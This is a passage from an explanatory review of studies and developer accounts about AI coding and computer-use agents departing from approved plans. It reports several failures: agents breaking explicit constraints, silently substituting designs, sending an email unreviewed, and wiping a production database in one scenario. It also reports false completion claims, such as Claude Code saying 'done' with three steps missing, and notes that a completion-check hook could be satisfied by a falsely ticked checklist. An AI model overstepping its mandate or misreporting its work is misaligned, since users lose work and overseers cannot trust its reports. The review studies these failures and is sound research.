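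Execution deviation belongs to a group called adherence failures, along with ignored instructions, poor plans and failures to adapt. The group's share of reports fell from 31.43% to 20.65% over the 18 months. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so users now give them larger jobs and notice wasted time and money more. Complaints about waste and about agents that don't know when to stop grew, which would by itself lower the share of everything else. The figures also cover the whole group, so they don't show whether departures from plans became rarer.

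### Why the counts do not measure prevalence

Reddit posts can't be used to estimate how common departures are, because Reddit has no count of the tasks that went as planned. People are also more likely to post about a frustrating or unusual experience than a routine one. The sample leans towards programmers, and 57% of the posts came from two communities, r/LocalLLaMA and r/ClaudeAI.

The researchers compared the Reddit counts with the experience of 73 people who use agents regularly. In July and August 2026, each participant read about five of the 23 categories, with a short scenario for each, and said whether they had experienced that failure. There was almost no relationship between how the categories ranked among participants and how they ranked on Reddit (the correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). For example, 13 of the 16 participants who read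 about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it made up 1.3% of the Reddit reports.

Participants' memories were no more informative. Before showing participants any scenarios, the researchers asked them to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific delegation failure, and nobody mentioned flattery.

All of these methods can miss a silent change. If the developer in the schema example never learns about the old file, they can't post about it on Reddit or report it in a survey. Participants reported more experience of the failures they considered easier to notice, as one would expect if they often missed the others.

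### Serious failures and hidden ones

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, and they tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The researchers' examples of serious, hard-to-notice failures include taking consequential actions without asking and giving false accounts of the work.

These ratings are partly guesses, since about half came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Those who had experienced it rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than those who only found it plausible. People may overestimate dangers they have only read about, or those who reported experience may have been the ones who caught the problem early, before it did much harm.

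The pattern may not apply to execution deviation. The researchers identify five categories that differed reliably from the rest in seriousness, and execution deviation is not among them. People rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as more serious, and needless questions, false statements about available tools and stopping too early as less serious. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

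The scenarios also make it hard to know which part of a failure people were judging. In one execution deviation scenario, a user asks an agent to stop an application from creating two types of notification. The agreed plan includes an optional clean-up tool that the user can run later. Instead, the agent wipes the entire production database. Most people would call that serious, but it's impossible to tell from the rating whether they objected to the lost data, the broken agreement or the lack of warning. A fairer test of silent changes would include a scenario in which the agent departs from the plan and the result is fine.

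### What developers object to during the work

Session logs record objections as they happen, without relying on users to remember or post them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes where a developer corrected or pushed back against the agent, then a second pass to remove unsupported ones, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

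The researchers identified seven forms of misalignment. One episode can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaks an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 26.95% |
| Reports its own work inaccurately | 22.58% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnoses the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Goes beyond the request | 10.20% |
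| Runs a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

None of these is the same as departing from an approved plan. Some broken constraints are close to it, such as when an agent marks a task done without waiting for the explicit approval the developer required. Others involve the opposite problem, where the agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop asking.

Most inaccurate reports were premature claims of success. In 27.56% of them, the agent had also broken a constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the evidence showed otherwise. These cases make up about 6% of all episodes. A completion summary that claims "Fetched the current schema" after the agent has used the old one is similar, because the developer gets neither the requested work nor an accurate account of it.

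In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was that the developer had to do extra work or lost trust in the agent. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Developers evidently object well before anything breaks permanently. But the 90.50% includes work that was wrong and had to be redone, so it isn't evidence that they objected to good results.

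Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution visible in the logs. The outcome of the rest is unknown, partly because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked. Of the visible resolutions, 91.49% came from the agent after the developer pushed back, 5.52% from the developer taking over, and 2.99% from the agent correcting itself. This imbalance is partly because an episode enters the data only if the developer objects, so an agent that fixes its own departure first will usually leave no episode to count.

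Constraint violations were more common in terminal sessions (49.49% of episodes) than in code editor sessions (32.26%). Tang and colleagues note that people tend to delegate broader tasks in the terminal, though the two settings also involve different agents and work.

In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of episodes per user message fell from February 2025 to April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. In MANDATE's Reddit data, the share of adherence failures fell. Both trends can be right because the studies divide by different totals. Tang and colleagues count faulty code, which became a smaller part of their total and so raised the other shares. MANDATE leaves out plain coding errors and includes wasted time and money, which became a larger part of its total and so lowered the share of adherence failures. Neither trend gives the rate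 at which agents depart from plans.

Objections also do not show how many departures developers saw and accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that divergence did not predict later corrections, which suggests that the number may be large.

### Regret about competent work

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, come closest to separating the objections. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated it on several scales from 1 to 5. These are the averages for how well the task went, how far they trusted the agent, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

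| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 participants raised this as a concern, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent acted competently but wishes it had got authorisation first. They distinguish it from a loss of trust after a wrong result, and from "automation surprise", a term from aviation research for confusion about what an automated system has done or why.

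Sending the email wasn't a departure from the task, because the instructions were to write and send it. One participant acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email but still expected it to pause for review. Users who approve a plan that includes "send the email" may therefore not think they have approved whatever the agent writes. The email's quality may also have contributed to the reaction, since the email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks.

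The schedule task is more like an unannounced change of plan. OpenClaw gave the students a schedule and, without being asked, also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. One wrote that OpenClaw had created it "and failed to mention" it. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the lack of disclosure, because the schedule was useful and the file did no harm.

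Participants had little wish to approve actions during the schedule task (average 2.55). They might therefore have been satisfied with a sentence saying where the agent had saved the harmless extra file, whereas they wanted a chance to stop the email. This is an inference, because the study didn't include a version in which OpenClaw disclosed the file. The participants also came from one university, had little experience of agents and had not approved a plan. Even so, the study is the best evidence that people can mind not being told what an agent did even when they have no complaint about the result.

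Students' demand for approval was lowest for the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task, so stakes alone did not explain when students wanted control. In the assignment check, OpenClaw only gave advice that the student could verify before submitting anything, whereas the email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. The two tasks differ in too many ways to establish which difference mattered most.

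### Three developers' accounts

Individual posts give a clearer idea of what the writer minded. In each of the following cases, one person describes their own experience.

In *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, AndrewCurioso reports three departures from plans in Cursor within about two days. In auto mode, Cursor chooses the model. One plan was to reproduce a bug locally and fix it only after confirming the problem, but the agent skipped the check. In another case, it should have stopped after a few steps so the user could do something by hand, but it carried on. In the third, the user had asked it to test a script manually before changing the project's automated build process, but it changed the process first. At least once, the task list showed the first item as active for a long time, then showed every item as complete at the same moment.

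These departures came after planning, whereas in the confirmed Cursor bug in *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, work began without any approval. AndrewCurioso didn't object to every change of order and wrote that running the whole plan at once was sometimes fine. All three complaints concern steps meant to control what came next. If the agent fixes a bug before anyone has reproduced it, the fix has gone ahead without that check, even if it turns out to work.

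Cursor's staff replied that models differ in how strictly they follow the order of a plan and recommended choosing one the user trusts. They added that the agent tries to finish every item in one pass, so writing "wait" in the plan won't make it stop. They said the reliable method is to end the plan at the manual step and start the rest separately. A user who approves a plan containing a pause could reasonably expect the product to pause, or at least to warn that it can't.

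Amit Kothari, who runs a workflow software company, writes in *How to ensure Claude actually follows through on a plan* that Claude Code carried out nine steps of a 12-step plan and reported "done". When he checked the files, he found no trace of steps 4, 7 and 11. He says this happened three times. He blames the way Claude Code condenses long conversations, which is plausible, but he offers no log that would confirm it. The post includes no reply from Anthropic.

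Kothari objects to both the missing work and the false report. If Claude had listed the three steps as unfinished, Kothari could have asked for them immediately. The job would still have been incomplete, but he wouldn't have had to discover that himself.

The third account shows the lack of notice most clearly. In *Recommend A, implement A* (2026), a developer discusses file names with an AI assistant while working on a publishing tool. The assistant recommends putting the date at the start of each name, but instead writes a check that stops when two names clash and an option to override it. The two had discussed the design without a formal approval screen, and the post includes no reply from a vendor.

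The developer later found that the agreed design was faulty, because two articles with the same date and short title would get the same name. That didn't excuse the silent substitution. The post separates whether the code follows the plan from whether it meets the requirements. In its example, an agent replaces a faulty naming scheme with a sound one without saying so. The developer would not accept even that improvement until both sides had explicitly amended the plan. This standard is stricter than many users would apply, but it has a practical basis, since a developer who believes the old scheme is still in use may build the next piece of work around it.

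### How users respond

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. Some instead looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

Checking the code diff was more common. One developer went through it file by file, as they would with a colleague's work, and another read every line of serious projects because they might have to explain the code in a meeting. Some developers took less care with prototypes and let the agent make any changes. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the original fault.

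Many developers tried to prevent departures from the plan. They split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, or wrote the central part of the code themselves for the agent to build on. One considered the project's instruction file the most important thing to maintain. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone, and several felt they had little control over what an agent did.

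Stricter instructions were also the most common long-term remedy in the MANDATE survey, making up 36% of the changes described by participants who had experienced a failure. Those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose limiting the agent's permissions. One participant whose agent had overstepped its limits discarded all its changes, made the fix by hand, and from then on reviewed diffs before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary. The participant rated this failure only "slightly serious", so even failures with low ratings can cause a good deal of extra work.

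The agent may not follow instructions either. The developer in *Recommend A, implement A* added a rule against silently substituting another approach. If new evidence shows that the plan is wrong, the assistant must first explain the defect and agree on an amendment. The developer still catches departures, but can now point to the rule instead of arguing the case again. In *Cursor ignores rules and policies*, Cursor's staff call a custom rule a "soft constraint" that the model can break, and recommend plan mode, which the software enforces. Plan mode wouldn't have helped AndrewCurioso, whose problems began after approval.

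Kothari tried to enforce his rule with a script that runs whenever Claude tries to finish. It blocks Claude from stopping until its last message contains a section headed "Plan Completion Check", with a status for every step. In a test, he told Claude to leave the section out. The script blocked Claude from finishing, and Claude reread the plan, checked each step and added the section. Kothari says the system hasn't missed a step since.

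The script prevents Claude from finishing with only the word "done", but it only searches for the heading. Claude could still write the heading and tick all 12 steps without having done three of them.
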